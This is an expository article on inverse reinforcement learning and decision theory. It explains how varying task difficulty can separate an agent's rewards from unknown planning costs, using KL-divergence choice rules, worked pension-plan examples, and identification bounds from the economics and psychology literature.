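# When varying task difficulty identifies rewards despite unknown planning costs

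## Why can rewards not be read off behaviour at a single level of difficulty?

Economists and machine-learning researchers both try to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Economists have done this for decades, and machine-learning researchers since about 2000. In machine learning it is called inverse reinforcement learning, and an algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains an agent's behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and describe uses from Danish car taxes to route-finding. In the largest application they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery.

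Most of this work assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its mistakes are random slips around the best choice. This assumption fails when a choice is hard to think through. Someone who reads sixty pages of terms and then picks the worse of two pension plans may not care much about her income in old age, or she may care a great deal and have lost track of the terms. Her choice is the same in both cases. A natural remedy is to offer her the same two plans again with a one-page table instead of the sixty pages, and to attribute whatever changes in her choice to the difficulty of thinking and whatever stays the same to her preferences.

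The agent's reward for an option a, written u(a), is how much it values the outcome of a, not counting the effort of deciding. Planning cost is the effort of thinking about which option to take, measured in the same units as reward so that one can be subtracted from the other. A condition, d, is one setting of the task's difficulty, such as the one-page table or the sixty pages. The cost weight λ_d multiplies the planning cost in condition d and is larger when planning is harder. The default q(a) is how often the agent would take option a if it did not think at all, which might be high because a comes first on the form.

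Planning has a real cost for people. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, review experiments with a memory task in which people watch a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N places back. When they have the choice, people prefer small values of N. They give up money to avoid the hardest levels, and some accept physical pain instead. Researchers have not settled where this cost comes from, so an observer cannot take the right cost function from existing theory. In one account, which draws on information theory, the cost grows with the distance between the agent's initial leanings and its final choice probabilities. Those initial leanings play a role close to that of the default here.

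A quantity is identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. It is partially identified if they narrow it to a set of possible values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a lack of identification as a property of the model rather than of any estimator, so better software cannot fix it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives an example of partial identification, in which an agent faces different rewards in different environments and chooses how much costly information to gather before acting. The agent's choices yield a system of linear inequalities, and every combination of rewards and information cost that satisfies the system remains possible.

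### One success rate, two explanations

Suppose that success at some task is worth V to an agent. The agent chooses an effort e, which gives it a probability of success P(e) and takes an amount of thinking c(e). It picks e to maximise

V·P(e) − λ·c(e).

At the best level of effort, a little more thinking raises expected reward and planning cost by the same amount, so V·P′(e) = λ·c′(e), where the primes mark rates of change. Dividing both sides by λ leaves the two unknowns, V and λ, only as the ratio V/λ. Halving V therefore has the same effect on behaviour as doubling λ, so an agent that cares little about the reward looks like one that finds the task hard.

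For example, let P(e) = 1 − exp(−e) and c(e) = e. When V exceeds λ, the condition becomes V·exp(−e) = λ; otherwise the agent does not try. Since exp(−e) is the failure rate, an agent that tries fails with probability λ/V. Suppose it gets its tax return right 90 per cent of the time and its pension choice right 50 per cent of the time. Then V/λ is 10 for the tax return and 2 for the pension. If the two are equally hard to think about, the agent values a correct pension choice a fifth as much as a correct tax return. If the pension is five times as hard, the agent values them equally. If the pension is twenty times as hard, the agent values it four times as much. The success rates are the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from them which task the agent values more unless we also know the tasks' relative difficulty.

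Two similar ambiguities are harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward for every outcome, including failure, does not change how the agent acts, because it receives the constant whatever it does. Multiplying all rewards and planning costs by the same number only changes the units, like converting dollars to cents. For a single agent on a single task, V = 10 with λ = 5 and V = 2 with λ = 1 are therefore equivalent. Problems arise when an observer compares two tasks, people or conditions without knowing how their cost weights relate. A wrong guess about relative difficulty can then reverse the inferred preference between two outcomes, which a common change of units never does.

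The same confusion arises in choices between two options, where it affects how developers train language models. They show raters two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the votes. The usual model takes the log-odds of the vote (the logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities) to be the difference in reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) replaces this with a default plus the difference in reward times an attention multiplier, which plays the same role as 1/λ. A 60–40 vote has log-odds of about 0.4, which fits a reward gap of 0.4 at full attention and a gap of 4 at a tenth of it. Two answers may split the votes because they are almost equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few raters notice.

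Attention only rescales the rewards if it is the same for every pair of answers, but if it varies, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing constructs a case with three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters favour the better answer in each pair, but they attend ten times as closely when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. The lopsided vote for B over C then pushes B's fitted reward above A's. Variation of similar size occurs in an existing dataset of 31,854 judgements about tilted bars, where the experimenters had set the size of each gap. The sensitivity of people's choices to the gap differed by a factor of six across 25 participants. Attention, effort and eyesight may all have contributed, and their effects cannot be separated using the choices alone.

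Xing's model has one more unknown, the default, which makes the rewards even harder to identify. If the default can differ freely from pair to pair, any rewards can fit the votes, because each default can be set to make up the difference once the rewards are chosen.

### What an unrestricted planner permits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who makes no assumptions about how an agent thinks cannot infer both its rewards and its thinking from its behaviour, however much behaviour is available. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. A planner is any rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. All of the agent's competence, bias and confusion belongs to the planner. The observer sees the policy and looks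 for pairs of planner and reward function that would produce it.

The paper's first result is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. This can be proved in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy. Three degenerate pairs of planner and reward recur in the paper, and each would perfectly predict the behaviour of a man who walks to the bakery every morning. He may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. He may be a flawless optimiser whose only reward is for taking exactly the steps he takes. Or he may detest every one of those steps and be flawless at choosing what he detests.

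Such explanations are implausible, and the usual way to rule them out is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code turn a program for the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest that fit the behaviour, and a preference for simplicity favours them.

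Simplicity also fails to determine the sign of the reward. If we take a sensible pair of planner and reward, negate the reward, and have the planner negate its input, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. By this measure, a person who pursues what they want with ordinary human mistakes is about as simple as a person who wants the opposite and systematically acts against it.

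These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short, and that seems a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that the pair people would accept as correct is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record the exact size of each human bias (why, for instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine). This claim is less secure, but the result about the flipped sign does not depend on it.

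Watching the agent in more environments need not help either if its rationality is unknown. It helps with a fully rational agent because rewards that recommend the same action in one environment recommend different actions in another. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even though they assume the observer already knows the agent's policy in every situation, which leaves no further behaviour to collect. A new environment or level of difficulty makes the policy longer, and the planner that ignores rewards returns the longer policy.

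A poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix suggests what is missing. Alice is playing against Bob and holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think that his confidence means he has the better hand. These opposite rewards lead to the same call. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in practice one could tell which she wants by watching her in other circumstances, such as a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. This is a simple case of varying difficulty, because Alice no longer has to guess what Bob holds. If she still calls with a losing hand, she wants Bob to have the money. But the inference assumes that Alice wants the same thing in both hands, and that she can tell a winning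 hand from a losing one when she knows the cards. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people who judge one another in this way are already assuming a great deal.

So the method can still work despite the theorem, but only with assumptions about the planner. The theorem covers every conceivable planner, including those that ignore rewards or minimise them. An observer who admits only planners that maximise reward minus a planning cost has excluded both kinds. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair" and call for what they term normative assumptions, which are beliefs about planners and rewards that observation cannot supply.

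How much the observer can learn about the rewards depends on what she assumes about the agent. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove this for an agent that is still learning, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall against the best action shrinks to zero over time, she can find out which action is best, but no algorithm can recover how much better it is. She can recover the rewards themselves, given their sum, if she instead assumes that the probability of the agent choosing an action rises exponentially, at a known rate, with the agent's estimate of that action's reward, and that these estimates converge on the true rewards.

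Assumptions about behaviour can be false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think it unrealistic to expect any model of human behaviour to be free of error, and ask how much error an inference can tolerate. They cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors. Another option is to learn the planner from data, but an attempt to learn the planner and reward in two separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties.

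### How unmodelled differences distort estimates

Psychologists meet the V/λ confusion when they try to measure how costly a person finds mental effort. Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2018), in *Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance*, tested the consequences on simulated agents whose true costs they had set. In the reverse of the pension example, the experimenter knows the payment for success, holds the difficulty fixed, and tries to recover the cost. The equation is the same. Each agent chooses the intensity of mental control that maximises the value of a correct answer times its probability, minus a cost that rises with intensity.

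The recovery procedure starts with a demanding task, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The experimenter offers a range of payments for a correct answer, records accuracy at each, and uses an assumed curve linking control to accuracy to infer how intensely the agent exerted control. Because the agent has chosen the best intensity for each payment, the marginal cost at that intensity must equal the slope of the curve times the value of the payment. Adding up the marginal costs gives the whole cost function.

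The procedure works almost perfectly when its assumptions are correct. Musslick and colleagues simulated 100 agents whose cost parameters ranged from 1 to 4, and varied the payment from nothing to one dollar in one-cent steps. They regressed the true parameters on the estimates, and a slope of 1 would mean perfect recovery. The slope was 0.9997 when costs rose exponentially with control, 0.995 when they rose linearly and 0.953 when they rose quadratically.

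Next they let the agents differ in ways the experimenter ignored. The simplest such difference is in sensitivity to reward. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to one agent as the experimenter believes. She then multiplies the slope of the accuracy curve by twice the correct value, so her estimate of the marginal cost is exactly double the truth. She mistakes the agent's weak interest in money for a strong dislike of thinking.

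Practice also misleads the experimenter, because a practised agent needs less control to reach a given accuracy. In the curve that Musslick and colleagues used, raising the practice parameter from the assumed −7.5 to −6 lowers the control needed for 90 per cent accuracy from about 0.65 to 0.55. An experimenter who still assumes −7.5 infers 0.65, so she overestimates the agent's effort and concludes that it has little aversion to effort.

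Errors like these can reverse a ranking of agents by cost. In simulations of two agents with true cost parameters of 2 and 3, the agent with the lower cost appeared to have the higher one when the model omitted a large enough difference between them in amount of practice, sensitivity to reward or the value placed on accuracy for its own sake. The ranking stayed correct when the omitted difference was small or favoured the true order.

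In simulated populations of 100 agents, estimated costs matched true costs less closely as the unmodelled variation grew. On average, the correlation between them fell by about 0.06 for each unit added to the standard deviation of practice, about 0.02 for sensitivity to reward, and only 0.005 for the value placed on accuracy. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because these averages include some implausible populations. Sensitivity to reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of up to 10. At the upper limit, a normal distribution would make nearly half the agents dislike money. But the simulated accuracies contained no noise, so costs would be harder to recover from real data.

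In the last set of simulations, each agent performed two tasks, and its true cost in one was unrelated to its true cost in the other. When Musslick and colleagues raised the correlation in practice between the two tasks from zero to one, the correlation between the estimated costs rose by about 0.47. Doing the same with sensitivity to reward raised it by about 0.29, and doing so with the value placed on accuracy did not raise it. A psychologist with these estimates would wrongly report that people who find one task costly also find the other costly, when only practice or sensitivity to reward was correlated across the tasks.

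Cruder measures, such as error rate, have the same weakness. In a second set of simulations in *Decomposing Individual Differences in Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2019) found that an agent's error rate on the colour-naming task depended jointly on its practice, capacity for control, cost of control, speed of learning and sensitivity to reward.

In a later study from the same line of research, *Incentive Effects Capture Variability in Task-General Control Allocation*, Cheng, Leng and Shenhav (2025) had 106 people perform two tasks. They varied the pay and also the difficulty, by adding a distracting feature that either agreed or clashed with the right answer. People who sped up more for higher pay in one task tended to do so in the other, but the effects of difficulty on speed and accuracy showed no such relation between the tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to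 practice, since how much a distraction slows someone depends on how automatic her response to that feature is. Their finding is evidence against comparing the effects of difficulty between people or between tasks. It is weaker evidence against comparing one person's performance on one task at different levels of difficulty, provided that her practice does not change between the conditions.

### The assumptions that varied difficulty requires

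To infer rewards from choices at several levels of difficulty, an observer has to make three assumptions. The first, separability, is that the agent maximises expected reward minus a planning cost that does not itself depend on the rewards. The second is that the observer knows the functional form of the cost, which is the rule that turns a pattern of choice into a planning cost, so only the cost's weight is unknown. The third, invariance of rewards, is that the agent's rewards are the same in every condition compared, so that Alice wants the same thing whether or not she can see Bob's cards.

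## How does a change in difficulty separate reward from planning cost?

In the simplest case that satisfies all three assumptions, an agent chooses from a short list of options many times, first in an easy condition and then in a hard one. Its rewards and default stay the same. An observer records only how often the agent takes each option in each condition. From these frequencies, she can work out the relative sizes of the gaps between the rewards, even without knowing the default or the planning costs.

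The derivation uses a particular formula for planning cost, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the agent takes option a with probability p(a), and would take it with probability q(a) without thinking, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a)·log(p(a)/q(a)),

where the sum runs over all the options and the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the agent follows its default exactly, and positive otherwise. An agent whose default is to toss a coin between two options, and which after thinking always takes the better one, has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69.

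In condition d, the agent picks the probabilities that maximise its expected reward minus the planning cost:

Σ p(a)·u(a) − λ_d·D(p‖q).

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) shows that the agent always takes the best option in the limit as λ_d falls towards zero, and goes back to its default as λ_d grows without limit.

### Subtracting one condition from the other

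Suppose the agent has found its best probabilities, and consider moving a sliver of probability from option b to option a. Per unit of probability, the move adds u(a) − u(b) to expected reward and adds λ_d times log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b)) to planning cost. These two amounts must be equal, or the agent could do better by moving some probability one way or the other. Rearranging gives the log-odds of a against b in condition d:

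log(p_d(a)/p_d(b)) = log(q(a)/q(b)) + (u(a) − u(b))/λ_d.

Since this holds for every pair, p_d(a) is proportional to q(a)·exp(u(a)/λ_d). The agent shifts its default choice probabilities towards options with higher rewards, and shifts them less when planning is harder. Xing's model of inattentive raters has the same form.

A single condition cannot separate the two terms on the right. The agent may favour a because it values a more or because a is its default. But the default term is the same in both conditions, so it cancels when the observer subtracts the log-odds in condition 2 from the log-odds in condition 1:

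change in log-odds = (u(a) − u(b))·(1/λ_1 − 1/λ_2).

The second bracket is still unknown, but it is the same for every pair of options. The observer can therefore cancel it too by dividing the change for one pair by the change for another, which leaves the ratio of the two reward gaps.

Separating reward from planning cost requires the cost weights to differ between the two conditions. If the agent chooses the same way in both, either the change in the task did not alter the cost of planning or the agent values all the options equally, and the observer cannot tell which.

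### An example with three pension plans

Suppose the agent chooses among three pension plans, A, B and C, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Plan C comes first on the form, so an agent choosing without thinking would take C half the time, B 30 per cent of the time and A 20 per cent. The cost weight is 1 when the agent reads a one-page table and 2 when it reads sixty pages of terms. With the table, the rule gives A a weight of 0.2·exp(3), or 4.017, B 0.3·exp(1), or 0.815, and C 0.5. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5.333, gives the choice shares.

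| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Default | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Choice share, one page (λ = 1) | 0.753 | 0.153 | 0.094 |
| Choice share, sixty pages (λ = 2) | 0.474 | 0.262 | 0.264 |
| Log-odds against C, one page | 2.084 | 0.489 | |
| Log-odds against C, sixty pages | 0.584 | −0.011 | |
| Change in log-odds | 1.500 | 0.500 | |

Suppose the observer sees only the choices made with the one-page table and assumes a uniform default, so she reads the log-odds directly as reward gaps. She concludes that A's advantage over C is 4.3 times B's advantage over C, when it is 3 times. If she sees only the sixty-page choices, she also gets the order of B and C wrong, because the agent takes C slightly more often than B. Between the two conditions, the log-odds change by 1.5 for A over C and by 0.5 for B over C, which gives the correct ratio of 3 to 1.

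The example also shows that an agent's total planning cost is a poor guide to difficulty. With the table, the divergence and the total planning cost are both 0.739. With the sixty pages, the cost per unit of planning doubles, but the agent plans so much less that its total cost falls to 0.409. Its expected reward falls from 2.41 to 1.68, compared with 0.9 if it did no planning.

Real data are limited, and subtraction amplifies their noise. The change for B is small, and the agent rarely takes C when it has the table, so both quantities in the observer's ratio are noisy. If she sees 1,000 choices in each condition, the standard error of her estimated ratio is about 0.8, so she could easily get 2 or 4 instead of 3. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 60,000 choices in each condition.

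### What the subtraction leaves unknown

The overall scale of the rewards remains unknown, as it was with a single condition. Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in the logit model, which is this choice rule with a uniform default. Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model* that analysts can estimate only the product of the scale and the other coefficients, so they usually set the scale to 1. Swait and Louviere (1993) report in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison* that marketing researchers often overlooked this when they compared coefficients across data sets.

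Fixing the scale arbitrarily does not affect the ratios. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) infer rewards from two-player games in which the players' degree of randomness, which corresponds to λ, is unknown. They assume a value for the overall size of the rewards. In simulations, they set this value up to ten times too high or too low and still estimated the rewards' relative sizes just as accurately.

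An unknown scale still matters when the observer wants to compare two people, but including money partly helps. Suppose plan B is plan C with an extra $100 a year. The ratio then means that the agent values A's advantage over C three times as much as the extra $100, regardless of how hard the choice was.

An observer who knows neither the default nor the ratio of the cost weights beforehand also cannot infer them from the choice shares. Each row below reproduces the choice shares in both conditions exactly, with λ_1 set to 1.

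| λ_2 | Default for A, B, C | Reward gap, A over C | Reward gap, B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.061, 0.250, 0.688 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.324, 0.294, 0.382 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

The reward gaps keep their ratio of 3 to 1 in every row. The reason is visible on a graph where each condition is a point, with the log-odds of A against C on one axis and the log-odds of B against C on the other. As planning gets harder, the point moves along a straight line towards the default. Two conditions fix the line, and its slope gives the ratio of the reward gaps. The default lies on the line beyond the harder condition, but the observer does not know how far.

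The observer can still partially identify the agent's default. The log-odds of B against C are already slightly negative with the sixty pages, and they would be even lower if the agent did not think at all. So the default must favour C over B, although she cannot tell by how much.

If she knows the default, she can also recover the ratio of the cost weights. In the example, the default log-odds of A against C are log(0.2/0.5), or −0.916. Subtracting this from the observed log-odds leaves 3.0 with the table and 1.5 with the sixty pages. These are the same reward gap divided by λ_1 and by λ_2, so λ_2 is twice λ_1, and planning is twice as hard with the sixty pages. She needs the default log-odds of only one pair, provided the agent does not value the two options equally.

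But an observer who knows the whole default does not need a second condition to find the ratio of the reward gaps. With the table alone, the corrected log-odds are 3.0 for A and 1.0 for B. Varying the difficulty is most useful when the observer does not know what the agent would do without thinking.

Some researchers measure or stipulate the default. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, a study of human navigation, uses the routes that participants learned in training. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* uses the movements of a mouse that does not know where the platform is. Both choices are reasonable, but neither directly measures what the same person or mouse would do on the test without thinking.

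### Knowing which condition is harder

The observer also has to know which condition is harder. If she swaps them, 1/λ_1 − 1/λ_2 changes sign in her calculation, and so does every reward gap, so she concludes that the agent likes C best and A least.

The choices would not reveal the mistake. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C were −3, −1 and 0, and the agent by default took A 91 per cent of the time, B 7 per cent and C 2 per cent. If the cost weight were 2 for the one-page table and 1 for the sixty pages, the choice shares would match those in the first table. This agent takes A out of habit even though A has the lowest reward, and it chooses A less often when thinking is easier.

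In many experiments it is obvious which condition is harder, since a shorter deadline leaves less time to think. It is less clear when the conditions differ in presentation, because some people may find a dense table harder than several pages of prose. Information about the default would also help. If the observer knows that the agent, when not thinking, takes A at some rate other than nine times in ten, she can rule out the reversed explanation.

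The order of difficulty does not by itself rule out an agent that seeks the worst outcome. Ortega and Braun's formula allows negative cost weights, and in the limit these describe a "perfectly 'anti-rational'" actor that always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about the flipped sign implies that reversing the signs of both the rewards and the cost weights would leave the agent's choices unchanged, so the observer has to assume that cost weights are positive.

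### Why there must be at least three options

The observer needs at least three options to learn a ratio of reward gaps, because two options have only one gap. With two options, if the agent takes A more often when planning is easier, the observer learns that the agent prefers A but not how strongly. In general, n options have n − 1 reward gaps measured from a common option, and the subtraction fixes them up to a common factor, which leaves n − 2 ratios.

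An observer who can offer only two options at a time could combine several pairs, but she would have to assume something about how difficulty compares across tasks, as with the tax return and the pension. She could compare the agent's choice between two pension plans with its choice between two health plans, each at two levels of difficulty. The unknown factor 1/λ_1 − 1/λ_2 then cancels only if it is the same for both choices. Putting all the options on one list avoids this assumption, because the agent plans a single choice and the rule gives that choice a single cost weight in each condition.

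### Where the cost formula comes from

The subtraction works because the divergence makes log-odds change in proportion to reward gaps. Other costs lead to other choice rules, as *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows for costs of information. So it matters whether there is any reason to expect planning costs to take the form of this divergence.

Ortega and Braun derive this cost from three axioms about narrowing down possibilities. The cost depends only on probabilities, narrowing down in two steps costs the same in total as doing it in one, and reaching a less probable result costs more. The only cost that satisfies all three is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability. They motivate the axioms with physics, where the work needed to push a gas molecule into one part of a box depends on the logarithm of how far the gas is compressed.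 The cost weight acts as an exchange rate between information and energy.

The second axiom is a strong assumption about people. It implies that narrowing sixteen equally likely options to four has the same planning cost as narrowing four to one. But someone choosing a pension might discard twelve bad plans at a glance and then spend an evening on the last four.

Economists reached the same rule through rational inattention, a family of models in which an agent chooses how much costly information to gather before acting. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, the agent does not initially know what each option is worth, and the cost of investigating is proportional to the expected reduction in its uncertainty, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it has to ask. Matějka and McKay prove that the best strategy chooses option a with probability proportional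 to q(a)·exp(u(a)/λ), where q(a) is how often the agent takes option a on average across all the situations it thinks possible. If the options look alike before the agent investigates, q is uniform and the rule becomes the ordinary logit model. Because q is part of the agent's strategy, it can shift when difficulty changes.

*Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) gives a third derivation, in which the agent makes an effort to avoid mistakes. The paper subtracts the unpleasantness of this effort from the agent's payoff as a separate term, which is another form of the separability assumption. It then gives axioms that lead to a particular measure of effort, with the logit model as a special case.

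These derivations do not require people to calculate a divergence. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) treats the agent as trying to get the most reward but running out of resources partway. To an outside observer, the agent appears to trade reward against planning cost. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes a version in which the agent samples options until its resources run out.

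A sampling procedure reproduces the pension example exactly. The agent draws a plan at random from its default distribution and accepts it with probability exp((u(a) − 3)/λ_d), where 3 is the best reward available. If it rejects the plan, it draws again. A larger cost weight λ_d makes the agent more likely to accept a worse plan. It always accepts A, but it accepts C 5 per cent of the time in the easy condition (the one-page table) and 22 per cent of the time in the hard one (the sixty pages). On average it considers 3.8 plans in the easy condition and 2.4 in the hard one.

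The logit model also has an older justification that involves no planning. Random noise with a particular distribution is added to the value of each option, and the agent takes the option with the highest resulting value. The cost weight then measures the amount of noise. An observer cannot distinguish this account from a planning cost using choice frequencies, but the subtraction gives the same reward ratios under either, as long as the noise changes only in size and its distribution keeps the same shape. The observer therefore needs to know which account is right only to describe the agent's thinking, not to infer its rewards.

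### How researchers use it to model planning

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lists planners with this cost as one of eleven families. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) uses such a planner as a model of the brain, building on Emanuel Todorov's work in control engineering. Because the agent is penalised for departing from its default, it can plan quickly for new goals but stays biased towards its habits. Piray and Daw use this bias to explain why people find the colour-naming task hard.

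Reaction times give some evidence that the divergence tracks human planning. In *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020) had 50 people each solve 50 mazes, and timed how long they looked at each maze before their first move. A model with a uniform default predicted how much planning each maze called for at the start. Its predictions explained only 12 per cent of the variation between mazes in average reaction time (on a log scale), but the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm, explained just 0.3 per cent.

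In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) ran the experiment closest to this method. They gave 30 people puzzles with eight possible answers, only one of them correct, and time limits of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They fitted the choice rule to each person's answers, with one set of rewards for each puzzle and one value of 1/λ for each time limit. They had to fix the scale by hand to get a unique solution, for the reason already given. The fitted 1/λ rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled.

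Ortega and Stocker estimated the default from how often each person gave each answer over all puzzles and time limits, rather than cancelling it by subtraction. Their estimate therefore mixes answers people had thought about with answers they hadn't. Even so, the average error of the fit was 0.035 bits with this default and 0.050 with a uniform one. This comparison would have been impossible at a single time limit, because the fitted rewards could have been adjusted to compensate for any default. They needed several time limits to show that people fall back on favourite answers when rushed.

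One of their results shows why an observer should interpret fitted rewards carefully. Participants had practised four of the puzzles, and for these the correct answer had the highest fitted reward. For a fifth puzzle, which they had not practised, the fitted rewards were nearly flat and varied from person to person. Participants had no obvious reason to care less about solving that puzzle, but they had not learned its answer. The subtraction recovers what an agent moves towards when it can think more, which matches what the agent wants only if more thinking helps it find the option it wants.

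## How much must be known about the form of the planning cost?

The subtraction of log-odds gives the right ratios of reward gaps if the planning cost is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. An observer rarely has independent grounds for that formula, so she needs to know what she can infer with less. Let C(p) be any planning cost that depends on the choice probabilities p. In condition d the agent maximises

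u·p − λ_d·C(p),

where u·p is short for Σ p(a)·u(a), the expected reward. Assume only that C is convex, which means that a mixture of two patterns of choice never costs more than the average of their costs. This is a mild assumption, because an agent can toss a coin between two ways of planning and pay the average.

### A separate unknown cost in each condition

Suppose C may be a different convex function in each condition. Then any rewards fit any choices. To prove it, take any candidate rewards u and the probabilities p_d that the observer saw in condition d. Set λ_d to 1 and give the agent the cost

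C_d(p) = u·p + ½·Σ (p(a) − p_d(a))².

The squared term has zero slope at p_d, so the slope of the cost in the direction of each option equals that option's reward. Subtracting this cost from the expected reward leaves −½·Σ (p(a) − p_d(a))², which is highest only at p_d, so the agent chooses exactly as the observer saw. The observer can construct such a cost for every other condition too, so adding conditions does not help identify the rewards.

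This construction satisfies separability even though the rewards appear in the formula, because C_d is a fixed function that would stay the same if the agent's rewards changed. But the observer sees the agent with only one set of rewards, so she cannot detect the coincidence.

The costs need not look contrived either. In the pension example, suppose the agent's rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, so it likes A least. The divergence and the cost weights of 1 and 2 stay the same, but the default now differs between conditions. If the agent's default is to take A 93 per cent of the time with the one-page table and 69 per cent with the sixty pages (with suitable defaults for B and C), its choice shares match the original ones exactly.

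Here every planner maximises reward minus a convex cost, and the observer still learns nothing about the rewards. Excluding the planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that ignore or minimise rewards is therefore not enough. Econometricians meet the same limit in models of costly attention. Kristensen and Zhu (2026) show in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* that very little can be learned in these models without exclusion restrictions and some known structure.

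### One unknown cost with a changing weight

Now suppose that both conditions share the same C. The observer does not know what C is, but she knows that the cost weight is smaller in the easy condition: λ_e < λ_h. Let p_e and p_h be the agent's choice probabilities in the easy and hard conditions. The agent could have used either pattern in either condition, so each must be at least as good as the other where the agent used it:

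u·p_e − λ_e·C(p_e) ≥ u·p_h − λ_e·C(p_h),

u·p_h − λ_h·C(p_h) ≥ u·p_e − λ_h·C(p_e).

Write G for the gain in expected reward, u·(p_e − p_h), and K for the difference in planning, C(p_e) − C(p_h). The two inequalities then become

λ_e·K ≤ G ≤ λ_h·K.

If K were negative, λ_e·K would be larger than λ_h·K, which contradicts this. So K is at least zero, and therefore G is too:

u·(p_e − p_h) ≥ 0.

Expected reward cannot fall when planning gets cheaper. Any candidate rewards that violate this inequality are wrong.

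The observer cannot rule out any rewards that satisfy the inequality, because some planning cost makes them fit the agent's choices in both conditions. Suppose the planning cost depends only on the expected reward that the agent achieves, along a curve that gets steeper as expected reward rises. The agent then increases its expected reward until the slope reaches 1/λ_d. To fit the observed choices, the slope must be 1/λ_h at the expected reward from the hard condition and 1/λ_e, which is steeper, at the expected reward from the easy one. Since expected reward is at least as high in the easy condition as in the hard one, some curve of this kind has both slopes. (If the two expected rewards are equal, the curve has a kink there.) Such an agent is indifferent between patterns of choice with the same expected reward. If the observer requires each observed pattern to be the agent's only best choice,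 and the two patterns differ, the inequality becomes strict.

This construction works for any two weights in the right order, so learning that planning is exactly twice as hard with the sixty pages would not rule out any candidate.

In the pension example, A's share rises by 27.9 percentage points when the agent gets the one-page table. Of these, 10.9 come from B and 17.1 from C, so the inequality is

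0.109·(u(A) − u(B)) + 0.171·(u(A) − u(C)) ≥ 0.

A weighted average of A's advantages over the other two plans cannot be negative, so A cannot be the worst plan. Every ranking in which A comes first or second remains possible.

| Candidate rewards for A, B, C | Expected reward, sixty pages | Expected reward, one page | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 (the true rewards) | 1.68 | 2.41 | Yes |
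| 3, 5, 0 | 2.73 | 3.02 | Yes |
| 2, 0, 3 | 1.74 | 1.79 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1.05 | 0.43 | No |

The second row doesn't determine whether A or B is better, even though the agent takes B less often when planning is easier. A's merits may be easier to discover than B's, in which case an agent with a little more capacity to plan will use it to tell A from C. As long as A is better than C, B's advantage over C can be up to 2.57 times A's.

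Further conditions narrow the range. Suppose the observer also sees the agent choose with a cost weight of 0.5, still without knowing that its behaviour follows the divergence. A's share rises to 97 per cent, and the upper limit on B's advantage over C falls from 2.57 to 1.69 times A's. The observer still cannot tell whether A or B is better. If planning had no cost in one condition, the agent would always take the best plan there, so the observer would learn that A is best, but not by how much.

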